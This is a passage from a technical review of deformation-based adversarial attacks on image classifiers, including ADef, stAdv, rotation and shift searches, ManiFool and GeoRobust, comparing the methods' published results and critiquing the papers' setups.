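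ADef outputs the repeatedly deformed image unless it needs the overshoot, but the reported displacement is that of the summed deformation field. Repeated deformation can blur fine texture, so some of the attack's effect could come from blurring rather than displacement. Applying the summed field once to the original image and checking whether the label still changes would separate the two effects.

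### Results on normally trained models in 2018

Alaifari and colleagues attacked two networks trained on ImageNet, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101, with photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They scaled and cropped each photograph to a square, 299 pixels wide for Inception-v3 and 224 for ResNet-101. They used a filter width of 1 pixel, and the only candidate class was the one with the second-highest score. They also attacked a small convolutional network on the MNIST test digits, with a filter width of half a pixel and all nine wrong digits as candidates.

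An attack counted as successful if the network mislabelled the deformed image and the summed field displaced no point by more than 3 pixels. The success rates below cover only images the network labelled correctly before the attack, and the averages cover only successful attacks.

| Network | Success rate | Average maximum displacement (pixels) | Average largest pixel change (scale 0 to 1) | Average rounds |
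|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 99.90% | 1.09 | 0.69 | 9.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 99.78% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 4.2 |

The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs, so these rates leave roughly 410 failures among 38,800 attacks on Inception-v3 and 85 among 38,500 on ResNet-101. Most successful fields had maximum displacements far below the limit of 3 pixels, but the range was wide. Three of the Inception-v3 examples that Alaifari and colleagues print have maximum displacements of 0.06, 0.91 and 2.79 pixels.

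ADef changed the most altered pixel in an average photograph by about 50 of 255 grey levels, whereas noise attacks on ImageNet usually change each pixel by at most 2 to 16. Alaifari and colleagues nevertheless describe their ImageNet examples as not visibly different from the originals.

ADef did not reach these near-perfect rates in a later comparison. In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with full access to four models. The models mislabelled between 55.7% and 81.5% of the deformed images, including images they had mislabelled before deformation. The table corrects for those by assuming that they stayed mislabelled.

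| Model | Mislabelled before the attack | Mislabelled after ADef | Estimated success on correctly labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2 | 12.1% | 56.6% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 55.7% | 52% |
| MobileViT-s | 7.8% | 80.8% | 79% |
| ViT-B | 8.9% | 81.5% | 80% |

The lowest figures are the most surprising, because ADef had succeeded 99.78% of the time on ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, and the eight other unrestricted attacks in the comparison left ResNet-50 with 88% to 99% of images mislabelled. Chen and colleagues used each attack's default settings and do not explain the difference from the 2018 results. The settings or the code could be responsible as easily as the models, so it remains unclear how often ADef works on a current classifier. ADef was the fastest attack, taking 0.41 seconds per image on MobileNet-v2, compared with 3.86 seconds for the next fastest.

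### What wider smoothing costs

Alaifari and colleagues repeated the Inception-v3 attack with five filter widths and the same limit of 3 pixels. The success rates again cover only photographs that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

| Filter width (pixels) | Success rate | Average maximum displacement (pixels) | Average largest pixel change (scale 0 to 1) | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
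| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.53 | 0.16 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 | 0.26 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 | 0.31 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 | 0.37 | 5.5 |

Displacement grows with the filter width, as expected if smoothing cancels opposing vectors and lengthens what remains. A width of 1 lowers the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points and takes one fewer round. At a width of 8, almost a third of the attacks fail.

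An attack also counts as a failure if it changes the label with a field longer than 3 pixels, so the third of the photographs on which ADef failed did not necessarily all resist smooth deformation. Alaifari and colleagues give a photograph of a recreational vehicle at width 8 as an example of an attack that fails their criterion. They caution that the limit may be "rather conservative" for smooth fields on large images. Rotating a 299-pixel photograph by one degree moves its corners 3.7 pixels, which exceeds the limit, though hardly anyone would notice the rotation. The experiment shows that ADef needs longer displacements when neighbouring pixels have to move together.

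### Does moving pixels by less than one pixel change a shape?

An object's shape usually means its outline and proportions, which a displacement of 0.6 pixels changes only slightly. That distance is 0.2% of the width of a 299-pixel photograph. Moving each side of a car outward by 0.6 pixels would make the car less than 1% wider if it filled half the picture's width. ADef's deformation fields also seldom move pixels so uniformly, because a filter width of 1 coordinates movement across only a few pixels.

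What such a field mostly changes is the brightness of pixels along edges. If a displacement is small, the brightness at pixel u changes by about ∇x(u) · τ(u). For a greyscale image without smoothing, substituting ADef's formula for τ(u) gives

change at u ≈ c · w(u) · ‖∇x(u)‖₂²

where w(u) is the score's gradient at that pixel and c is the same constant for the whole image. The corresponding step in "DeepFool" changes the pixel by a constant times w(u). To a first approximation, then, an unsmoothed ADef step is the older attack's noise multiplied by the square of the local slope. A pixel where brightness changes by 0.6 per pixel gets 100 times as much of it as one where brightness changes by 0.06. In this limit, the geometry determines where the noise may go, and nothing has to bend.

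Some deformed images even stay within the usual limits on pixel changes for noise attacks. In one of Alberti's examples, a photograph of a ptarmigan is classified as a partridge after a deformation that changes no pixel by more than 0.027, or about 7 grey levels.

Xia and Li prove a related link between the two kinds of attack. By the chain rule, a model's gradient with respect to displacement is at most a constant times as large as its gradient with respect to pixel values. A model that barely reacts to small noise of any kind therefore cannot react strongly to very small displacements. The reverse does not follow, because a model can be sensitive to noise in a flat patch of sky, and no small deformation can create that noise.

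Smoothing makes a deformation geometric by forcing neighbouring pixels to move together, so an edge shifts or bends as a unit and the attacker can no longer choose the noise pixel by pixel. On photographs, ADef did best with little or no smoothing, so its highest success rates came from the deformation fields that least resemble a change of shape.

Digits are a partial exception. A displacement of 1.1 pixels is 4% of the width of an MNIST image, enough to bend a pen stroke. Alaifari and colleagues noticed that the deformed digits sometimes had features of the wrong class. In one case, the top of a 4 had curved slightly, making it look more like a 9. Here the classifier was responding at least partly to shape, and more deformation in the same direction would eventually change a person's answer too.

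Xia and Li classify attacks by what the attacker alters, as "intensity perturbations" or "location perturbations", and avoid the word "shape". The Foolbox documentation also describes ADef as an attack that "changes the locations of pixels". These references to location fit ADef's results on photographs better than "shape-based", which describes how an attacker could change an image rather than what a viewer would see.

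The skull deformations of Friedrich and colleagues are meant to show surgeons a different anatomy, so "shape" is the right word for what they change. Their optimization continues after a label changes, pushing the input past the decision boundaries of several classifiers at once by a set margin in the logits. ADef stops as soon as one network gives a wrong label, so nothing drives it to deform the image more than it takes to fool that network.

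## stAdv, which optimizes one smooth displacement field

In stAdv, the attacker chooses a wrong class t beforehand, and an optimizer then revises the displacement field τ to make one number as small as possible. Xiao and colleagues define that number as

L_adv + λ · L_smooth

L_adv is a misclassification loss that is high while the classifier prefers another class to t. L_smooth is the smoothness penalty from the section on displacement fields. The weight λ sets how many logit points each unit of roughness adds to the total loss.

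### The misclassification loss and its missing minus sign

An optimizer cannot work on the label directly, because the label stays constant until the image crosses a decision boundary and so has no useful gradient. Xiao and colleagues instead use a loss that Carlini and Wagner had designed for a noise attack. With Z for the logits of the deformed image, its usual form is

L_adv = max( max Zᵢ − Z_t , −κ ), where the inner maximum runs over all classes i except t

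If the correct class has a logit of 8, another class 6 and the target 5, the loss is 3. Lowering the correct class's logit to 5.5 reduces the loss to 1, and the attacker then has to close the gap between the other class and the target.

The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target must lead before the loss stops falling. With κ = 5, the optimizer keeps changing the image until the target leads by 5 points. Xiao and colleagues print κ without the minus sign, so κ = 5 would instead hold the loss at 5 once the target trails by 5 points or less. In the example above, where the target trails by 3, the gradient would be zero from the start and the image would never change. The error did not affect their experiments, which used κ = 0, and the public reimplementation by Dumont (2018) includes the minus sign.

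With κ = 0, the best field leaves the image almost exactly on the decision boundary. Once the target class's score matches the highest other score, only the smoothness penalty still has a gradient, and following it makes the field smoother. Rounding the pixels to 256 grey levels could then restore the correct label. A positive κ gives a safety margin but usually requires a rougher field.

### How λ trades smoothness against success

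Suppose the target class's score is 3 points below the highest score and the optimizer can choose among three displacement fields. The last three columns give the total loss for different values of λ.

| Field | Remaining gap | Smoothness penalty | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No displacement | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gentle bend | 1 | 10 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Rough distortion | 0 | 50 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 25 |

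At λ = 0.005, the rough distortion has the lowest loss, and the target class ties for the highest score. At λ = 0.05, the gentle bend has the lowest loss, and the attack fails. At λ = 0.5, the unchanged image has the lowest loss.

A higher λ also makes pixels move in larger groups. Suppose that each pixel adds 0.1 points to the target's score for every pixel it moves to the right. If one pixel moves right by one pixel on its own, its displacement differs from that of its four neighbours. The penalty counts each pair twice, so the move adds 8λ to the penalty, and the gain in score exceeds this only if λ is below 0.0125. Moving a block of k by k pixels the same distance adds 0.1k² to the score and 8kλ to the penalty, because displacements differ only across the block's border. At λ = 0.05, the gain exceeds the penalty only if the block is more than four pixels wide.

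Xiao and colleagues write that they used λ = 0.05 in all experiments, but their appendix describes searching values of λ between 0.0005 and 0.05 for the smallest deformation that still succeeds. The value 0.05 does not transfer easily to other set-ups. The penalty is a sum over all pixels, and a 299 × 299 photograph has 114 times as many as an MNIST digit. If a network has larger logits, the same penalty is weaker relative to the adversarial loss. Measuring displacements on a scale from −1 to 1 across the image, instead of in pixels, also makes the penalty for a digit about 14 times smaller.

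### From a zero field to a wrong label

stAdv uses the L-BFGS optimizer. Newton's method would use the full matrix of second derivatives, which has about 2.5 million entries for an MNIST digit and 32 billion for a 299×299-pixel photograph. L-BFGS instead uses the gradients of recent steps. The stadv package, which contains Dumont's code, keeps the last 20. L-BFGS needs only the loss and its gradient, although Alaifari and colleagues call it a second-order solver.

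Each iteration has four steps:

1. Deform the original image with the current field, using bilinear interpolation.
2. Run the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate to find how the loss changes with each displacement vector.
4. Combine this gradient with the curvature estimate to get a direction, try a step, and shorten it if the loss does not fall enough.

The table shows how the optimization might change the field at the two neighbouring pixels from the ADef section. The target initially trails by 0.6 points. It gains 0.4 points for each pixel the first reading point moves right and loses 0.3 for each pixel the second moves right. With λ = 0.05 and no other pixels, the penalty term is 0.1 times the difference between the two displacements.

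| Stage | First displacement | Second displacement | L_adv | Penalty term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero field | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Trial step, too long | 3.2 | −2.4 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Step cut in half | 1.6 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Back to the boundary | 1.03 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Along the boundary | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Smoothest solution | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

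The optimization continues after the label changes at the third row. The penalty first reduces the difference between the two displacements until the target no longer leads. After that, the loss can fall further only if both displacements grow while their difference shrinks. The smoothest solution moves both pixels 6 places in the same direction, because the penalty doesn't depend on the displacements' length. In a real image, the slopes change from pixel to pixel, so the search can converge much earlier.

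Starting from exactly zero would make the software return an undefined gradient, because the penalty contains a square root, whose derivative is infinite at zero. According to its documentation, stadv avoids this by adding 0.00000001 inside the root.

In the package's demonstration, Dumont makes a small network classify a handwritten 0 as a 2. The run starts from random displacements of between 0 and 1 pixel in each direction, with λ = 0.05. The penalty term for such a field is about 84. After 8 iterations and 73 loss evaluations, the total was 3.04. Because the network now classified the image as a 2, L_adv was zero and the whole loss came from the penalty. That corresponds to an average difference of about 0.02 pixels between neighbouring vectors.

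The solver stopped because the loss no longer fell measurably, although some gradient components were still clearly nonzero. At a smooth minimum, they would all be zero. L-BFGS is designed for smooth functions, but this loss has kinks wherever a reading point crosses a pixel or a different class becomes the highest-scoring one other than the target. With κ = 0, it has another kink at the decision boundary, where the best field lies. L-BFGS may therefore not return the smoothest field that fools the classifier.

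### Step by step against ADef

| | ADef | stAdv |
|---|---|---|
| Image deformed in each round | The previous round's result | The original |
| Change to the field | Smallest ℓ2 step that closes the gap in a linear model | Step that lowers the total loss |
| Smoothness | Gaussian filter of fixed width | Penalty weighted by λ |
| Wrong class | Usually the candidate that needs the smallest field, chosen anew each round | One target, fixed beforehand |
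| End of the search | First wrong label, or arrival at the boundary | Loss stops falling |

Because stAdv always starts from the original image, it avoids the blur that accumulates in ADef, and its final field is the exact displacement. It can also completely remove a displacement that turns out to be useless, whereas ADef can only apply the opposite displacement to an already blurred image.

ADef has the advantage of needing no λ. It computes the size of each step from the gap and the gradient, with no penalty that could stop the attack from deforming the image at all. It also keeps the displacements short, while stAdv restricts only the differences between neighboring ones. However, ADef's Gaussian filter smooths equally everywhere, while stAdv allows an abrupt change in one place if this raises the target's score enough to outweigh the penalty.

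Fixing the target class can force an attack to deform the image more. When Alaifari and colleagues ran ADef on a handwritten 9 with one target at a time, it needed a maximum displacement of 0.57 pixels to produce a 4 but 2.53 pixels to produce a 1. An untargeted attack can produce the 4, but stAdv has to reach whatever class the attacker chose. An attacker with enough time can still try every class as the target and keep the smoothest result.

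### White-box results from 2018

Xiao and colleagues attacked three small convolutional networks for MNIST and two residual networks for CIFAR-10, none of them with any defence.

| Network | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 98.58% | 99.95% |
| MNIST, model B | 98.94% | 99.98% |
| MNIST, model C | 99.11% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 93.16% | 99.56% |
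| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 95.82% | 98.84% |

The wide ResNet has almost 100 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but the attack's success rate against it is less than one percentage point lower. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they counted images that the networks had misclassified before the attack. This matters less for a targeted attack, because the networks would already have given the target label to few of those images.

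The rates are not directly comparable with ADef's. ADef has the easier task because any wrong label counts as a success, but its deformations must stay within 3 pixels. stAdv has no such limit, so a success rate near 100% is little evidence that its deformations were small. For photographs, Xiao and colleagues show examples that fool Inception-v3 but give no success rate. Alaifari and colleagues were the first to publish one for deformations on ImageNet.

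*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) reports lower success rates from an independent test. The researchers wrote their own implementation because no public code for stAdv existed at the time. They used λ = 0.10, tried every wrong label as a target and left out images that the network had misclassified before the attack. The attack succeeded 92.6% of the time on an MNIST network and 83.4% on a 44-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. They also tested networks whose internal features rotate along with the image. Two of these lowered the success rate on MNIST to 77.7% and 80.1%, but a third barely changed it on CIFAR-10, at 83.1%.

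The doubled λ may explain part of the shortfall, since penalising roughness more heavily makes more attacks fail. The networks also differed, and the formula can be coded in more than one way. Dumont's version compares each pixel with its four diagonal neighbours, probably because Xiao and colleagues use the same symbol for a pixel's neighbours as for the four pixels around a reading point, which they list as top-left, top-right, bottom-left and bottom-right. With diagonal neighbours, the penalty never compares two pixels that share a side, except at the borders. If the pixels were divided into black and white like the squares of a chessboard, every black pixel could read from half a pixel to its left and every white pixel from half a pixel to its right, and the penalty would be zero away from the borders. Comparing pixels that share a side would add 4 to the penalty for every pixel.

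The penalty also depends on how the code handles the image borders. By default, the code fills the missing neighbours outside the image with copies of the vectors at the edge, so a uniform shift adds nothing to the penalty. The demonstration fills them with zeros instead, so shifting a whole MNIST digit by one pixel adds 220 to the penalty, or 11 logit points at λ = 0.05.

### Where the fields concentrate

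stAdv's vectors are longest near edges, and Xiao and colleagues also describe their direction. When a handwritten 0 became a 2, neighbouring vectors mostly pointed the same way, but the direction changed along the outline of the digit. They also made a network label the photograph of the mountain bike as a goldfish, a Maltese dog and a tabby cat. The displacements stayed in roughly the same area each time and differed in direction.

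The product of the score gradient and the spatial gradient explains both findings. The spatial gradient is the same for every target, so the displacements stay in the same area, but the score gradient depends on the target. In a greyscale image, the score gradient can lengthen, shorten or reverse the first step at a pixel, but that step always lies along the line on which brightness changes fastest. The step's direction can vary somewhat more in a colour image, because each of the three channels has its own spatial gradient.

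*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that, whatever the value of λ, the attack tends to permute pixels within small regions instead of transforming the object's overall shape. This fits the penalty, which adds up differences in displacement between adjacent pixels and doesn't take objects into account. *SSTA* (2023) enforces this concentration by first computing a mask of the image's salient region, then confining the deformation to it. It also replaces L-BFGS with AdamW, a form of gradient descent commonly used to train neural networks.

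### What the attention maps show

Xiao and colleagues also used class activation mapping (CAM), which highlights the regions of an image that support a class. The last convolutional layer of a network produces many feature maps, or channels, each with a value aₖ(p) at every position p. The map for class c adds them up with that class's weights:

m_c(p) = Σ wₖ,c · aₖ(p)

In the original photograph of the mountain bike, Inception-v3's map highlighted the bike. In the three deformed versions, it highlighted different regions, although people could hardly tell the pictures apart. In another photograph, which the network labelled "cinema", the map covered a tower and a building. After the attack changed the label to "missile", the map covered only the tower. Xiao and colleagues conclude that stAdv can mislead the network's attention.

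The maps are weaker evidence than they look, because each one shows a single class. Suppose a network has two channels and two positions. The first channel is 5 on the left and 1 on the right, and the second is 1 on the left and 4 on the right. If the "bicycle" score is the sum of the first channel and the "cat" score is the sum of the second, bicycle wins by 6 to 5 and its map peaks on the left. If an attack then raises the second channel on the right from 4 to 5.5, cat wins by 6.5 to 6 and its map peaks on the right. The highlighted region moves across the image even though the bicycle map is unchanged and the cat map already peaked on the right. So if each map shows the predicted class, as is usual, some of the movement comes from the new label alone. Comparing maps of the same class before and after the attack would separate the effect of the new label from changes within each map.

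An attack can also change the label while leaving the attention map almost unchanged. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) did this by attacking classifiers and their maps together. They attribute the result to the explanation method capturing only part of the classifier's behaviour. A change in the map is therefore not a reliable sign of why the label changed.

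### The version with a fixed displacement limit

Later evaluations often use the name stAdv for an attack with a fixed limit on the displacement field. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) describes a typical procedure, which resembles projected gradient descent on pixel values. The attacker starts with a random field within the limit and uses it to deform the original image. The attacker then computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the field, takes a step of fixed size based on the gradient's sign, and projects the field back if it exceeds the limit. The attacker repeats this process a set number of times. Like the original stAdv, the procedure updates the field rather than the image, so blur doesn't accumulate.

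*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* uses a similar formulation, keeping mainly stAdv's displacement field and bilinear interpolation. It drops the target class, replaces the logit loss with cross-entropy (the usual training loss), and replaces the smoothness penalty with a limit on the field's size.

A model could resist one version of the attack and fail against the other, because they search for different fields. The original looks for a smooth field that produces a chosen label, however far the pixels have to move. The bounded version looks for any field within the limit that causes an error. In the examples from the section on displacement fields, shifting an MNIST digit by 2 pixels across and 1 down has no smoothness penalty but exceeds a half-pixel limit. The random half-pixel jitter satisfies that limit, but its smoothness penalty of 1,512 would add the equivalent of about 76 logit points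 to the loss at λ = 0.05.

Sign-gradient steps also discard the gradient's size. A pixel with a faint brightness slope moves as far in one step as a pixel on a sharp edge, so the lengths of the displacement vectors no longer reflect where the attack has the most effect.

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) ran a bounded stAdv for 200 iterations against normally trained ResNet-50 networks. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.1% to 0.0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attack's success rate is therefore practically 100%, whether or not images misclassified before the attack are counted.

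The size of those deformations is harder to establish. For the ImageNet subset, Laidlaw and colleagues used a limit of 0.05 without giving a unit. If the unit is pixels, no pixel moved more than 0.05 pixels. If the limit refers to coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image, it equals 5.6 pixels for a photograph 224 pixels wide. For CIFAR-10, they say they kept stAdv's "original bounds", but the attack Xiao and colleagues published has no bound on displacement, so those bounds must come from a later implementation.

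## When gradient steps miss the worst deformation

An attacker needs only one deformation that fools a classifier, but someone testing the classifier needs a search that will find such a deformation if any exists within a given limit. On ordinary networks, gradient steps rarely fail to find one when every pixel can move separately, but they often fail when the image can only rotate and shift as a whole, even though there are then only three numbers to choose.

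### 200 gradient steps against 775 trials

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers by rotating images and shifting them horizontally and vertically. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image width, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet.

The rotation angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift determine the displacement of every pixel. The attacker computes the gradient for the horizontal shift by adding up the horizontal components of the derivatives α(u) over the whole image. The gradient attack started from a random transformation and took 200 steps in the direction that raised the loss. The grid search tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, for a total of 775 transformations. A third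 attack kept the worst of ten random transformations.

The table gives the accuracy of normally trained networks under each attack, measured on all test images, including those the networks misclassified before the attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
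| Worst of ten random transformations | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 transformations | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The grid search made the networks mislabel 74% of the MNIST images they had originally labelled correctly, 97% of those from CIFAR-10 and 59% of those from ImageNet. The gradient attack did so for about 20%, 32% and 17%, assuming that images the networks had already mislabelled stayed mislabelled. It therefore found only a quarter to a third as many vulnerable images as the grid search.

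Computing time does not explain the gap. If a backward pass through the network takes about as long as a forward pass, 200 gradient steps take as long as 400 trials, or about half the grid. Ten random trials would then take a fortieth as long as the gradient attack, yet they did more damage on all three datasets.

Rotation also pushes the corners of an image out of the frame. To check whether the lost corners caused the errors, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

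Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, found a similar gap on networks trained to resist rotations and shifts. On one CIFAR-10 network, a gradient attack left 88.84% accuracy and the 775-point grid left 64.26%. The gap is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the paper gives the number of gradient steps only for training, where it was five. If the test attack also used five steps, it could turn an image by at most 1.5 degrees from its random starting angle.

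The grid can also miss transformations that fool the model. When Yang and colleagues used a grid of 7,500 points instead of 775, accuracy fell by a further 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. The ImageNet grid is especially coarse, since neighbouring shifts are 12 pixels apart.

### Why the steps get stuck

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual images as the angle and shift varied, and found many local maxima where the loss is still low. The plots for MNIST digits had fewer local maxima but large flat regions where the gradient gives almost no direction. With pixel noise, by contrast, different local maxima tend to have similar loss values, so it matters little which one an attack reaches.

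Suppose the correct class leads by 3 points at 0 degrees, 1 point at 8 degrees and 4 points at 15 degrees, but trails by 2 points at 25 degrees. A gradient attack that starts anywhere between 0 and 15 degrees moves to 8 degrees and stops there, with the label still correct. The grid tests every second degree, so it tries 24 and 26 degrees regardless of the lead at 8. The ImageNet networks also often misclassified real images over several separate ranges of angles, with correct labels in between.

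Searching one kind of movement at a time also misses many errors. On MNIST, accuracy under grid search was 70.98% with rotations alone and 89.80% with shifts alone, but 26.02% with both. The model therefore classified many digits correctly under every rotation alone and every shift alone on the grid, but misclassified them under some combination of the two.

Random trials work well when fooling transformations are common. If a share p of the allowed transformations fools the network, ten random trials find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. That probability is 89% for p = 0.2 and 10% for p = 0.01. Engstrom and colleagues found that few of the transformations on the grid fooled the network for most images, but 20% or more did for a significant fraction of images.

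Poor local maxima may not be the whole explanation. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 60.93% after one random transformation and 62.69% after the gradient attack, which also started from a random transformation. If both drew from the same range, the attack's 200 steps gained nothing on balance, though even a climb to a poor maximum should raise the loss. The steps did help on a CIFAR-10 network trained against pixel noise, where accuracy was 33.24% after the attack and 58.33% after one random transformation. The normally trained network's gradients may have been too erratic to follow.

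*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) reports the same kind of landscape on MNIST and replaces gradients with evolution strategies, which sample many transformations and move towards the more harmful ones. Gradient methods can also miss harmful changes in brightness. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues enumerated brightness changes and found up to 64.8 times as many errors as a gradient-based method did.

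### ManiFool and the objection to it

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard had more success with gradients. Their algorithm ManiFool, from *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, starts with the score's gradient with respect to the pixels. Following that gradient directly would add noise, so ManiFool looks for the combination of small rotations, shifts or changes of scale whose effect on the pixels matches it most closely:

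u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f

Here f is the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score, and each column of J gives the rate at which every pixel changes as one parameter increases. The vector u is the amount to change each parameter. ManiFool applies the resulting transformation, then repeats the process on the new image until the label changes. It chooses the length of each step by a line search and adds part of the previous step, which helps it escape shallow local minima. It repeats this for each candidate wrong class and keeps the smallest transformation.

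To check ManiFool's results, Kanbak and colleagues ran it and Manitest, an exhaustive grid search, on 1,000 MNIST digits. The distances in the table are average path lengths through the transformed images, relative to the size of the original image.

| Allowed transformations | Parameters | ManiFool distance | Manitest distance | ManiFool time | Manitest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 2 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
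| Rotations and shifts | 3 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Scaling and shifts | 3 | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| Rotations, scaling and shifts | 4 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

ManiFool's transformations were 9% larger than Manitest's with two parameters, 5% to 7% larger with three and 1% larger with four.

Engstrom and colleagues objected that, with so many local maxima, it was unclear how close ManiFool comes to the results of exhaustive enumeration. The comparison with Manitest answers this for one small network on MNIST. Even there, a small average error could include some large ones. If 95% of the distances were exact and 5% were twice as long as necessary, the average would be only 5% too high. Kanbak and colleagues used ManiFool alone on ImageNet, so they had no such check on its scores for larger networks.

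The two sets of MNIST results are compatible because the attacks had different tasks. ManiFool starts from the original image and searches for a nearby decision boundary, without a fixed limit on the transformation. If it goes slightly too far, the distance it measures is still nearly right. The gradient attack by Engstrom and colleagues starts from a random transformation within a wide range and has to find one in that range that fools the classifier.

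Gradient steps can also refine the result of a random search. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rotated and moved three-dimensional models of objects to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. They took the best of 300 random poses and improved it by gradient descent, estimating the gradient from small changes in the pose. This method had a median success rate of 92%, compared with 78% for further random search. But each of the 100 gradient steps needed 18 images, two for each of nine parameters, while random search needed one image per step.

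### Searching the whole range for a landing system

In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) search for the worst transformation without using gradients. Their method, GeoRobust, divides the range of transformation parameters into boxes, tests the transformation at the centre of each box, and splits the most promising boxes into thirds. A box is promising if the classifier does badly at its centre or if the box is large enough that it could contain a much worse transformation. Because every region is eventually explored, the search gets as close to the worst transformation as the user wants, provided there is a limit to how fast the network's output can change as the transformation changes.

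*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) compares GeoRobust with random search and the gradient attack APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. The tests used a system for landing aircraft when satellite navigation is unreliable. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver uses them to compute the aircraft's position. An error of more than 1,000 metres counted as a failure.

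On 100 images, APGD did no better than random search when the attacks could change only the camera's roll angle, with limits from 2 to 30 degrees. GeoRobust caused the most failures at every limit. When the attacks could also change the contrast, APGD did worse than random search. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and moderate contrast changes, the median position error under APGD levelled off at about 500 metres, while the error under GeoRobust passed 1,000 metres within two seconds.

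A search over a single angle hardly needs a gradient, since trying every whole degree from −30 to 30 takes only 61 trials. Theau and Ducoffe attribute APGD's failure to local extrema, but their set-up may have contributed. When the network fails to detect the runway, they set the error to a constant 5,000 metres, which gives no gradient towards that kind of failure. They also had to replace the usual solver with a differentiable one. The two had similar median errors on the network's predictions, 5.9% and 6.8% of the true distance, but outliers raised the differentiable solver's mean error to 58.6%. An attack is designed to find such outliers, so the similar medians don't rule out the solver as a cause.

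### Why thousands of free directions help

ADef only has to close the gap between two scores, and it can adjust two numbers per pixel, so each pixel can move in whichever direction helps. A shift moves all pixels the same way.

Suppose a wrong class trails by 6 points on a 28 by 28 image, and the derivative vector of each of the 784 pixels has length 0.1 and a random direction. If every pixel moves along its own vector, the wrong class catches up in the linear model after a displacement of 6 / (784 × 0.1) = 0.077 pixels. If all pixels move by the same vector, most of their contributions cancel, leaving about √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 points per pixel of shift, so the shift has to be about 2.1 pixels long.

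A displacement of 0.077 pixels mostly stays where the linear model is useful, but a shift of 2.1 pixels crosses into other cells of the interpolated image, where the slopes may be quite different. The advantage is smaller in real images, because flat areas contribute nothing and neighbouring derivatives are not independent.

Random search becomes less effective as the number of parameters grows. In the linear model, a random step typically gains 1/√N as much as a gradient step of the same ℓ2 size, where N is the number of parameters. That is more than half as much with three parameters, but only about a fortieth with the 1,568 parameters of an MNIST displacement field. Wang and colleagues saw random search begin to fall behind grid search with only three parameters. On a ResNet-50 with 74% accuracy on ImageNet, both methods reduced accuracy to 58% using rotations alone. With shifts and scaling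 together, which take three parameters, random search reduced accuracy to 60% and grid search to 57%. Adding rotations as a fourth parameter lowered these figures to 49% and 46%.

Exhaustive search does even worse. Wang and colleagues prove that GeoRobust may need up to about (K/ε)ⁿ iterations to come within ε of the worst value, where K is a limit on how fast the loss can change and n is the number of parameters. Halving ε multiplies this bound by 8 with three parameters and by about 10⁴⁷² with 1,568.

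Several results support the argument that small linear steps suffice for full displacement fields. In Xia and Li's experiment, the first gradient step caused about two thirds of the accuracy loss that 20 steps did. ADef and stAdv fooled ordinary networks on about 99% to 100% of images in their original tests. A better search could therefore raise the success rate by at most about one percentage point, although it might still find smaller deformations. By contrast, the grid search over rotations and shifts lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 60 points more than gradient steps did.

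But these experiments differ in more than the number of parameters. A 30-degree rotation moves the corners of an MNIST image almost 10 pixels, while ADef's limit is 3. The loss can rise and fall more over the wider range, which alone could make gradient steps fail. ManiFool's results suggest that distance matters, because its gradient steps worked with as few as two parameters when they only had to reach a nearby boundary. The shrinking gap between ManiFool and Manitest fits the argument about free directions, but four parameters is still far fewer than 1,568.

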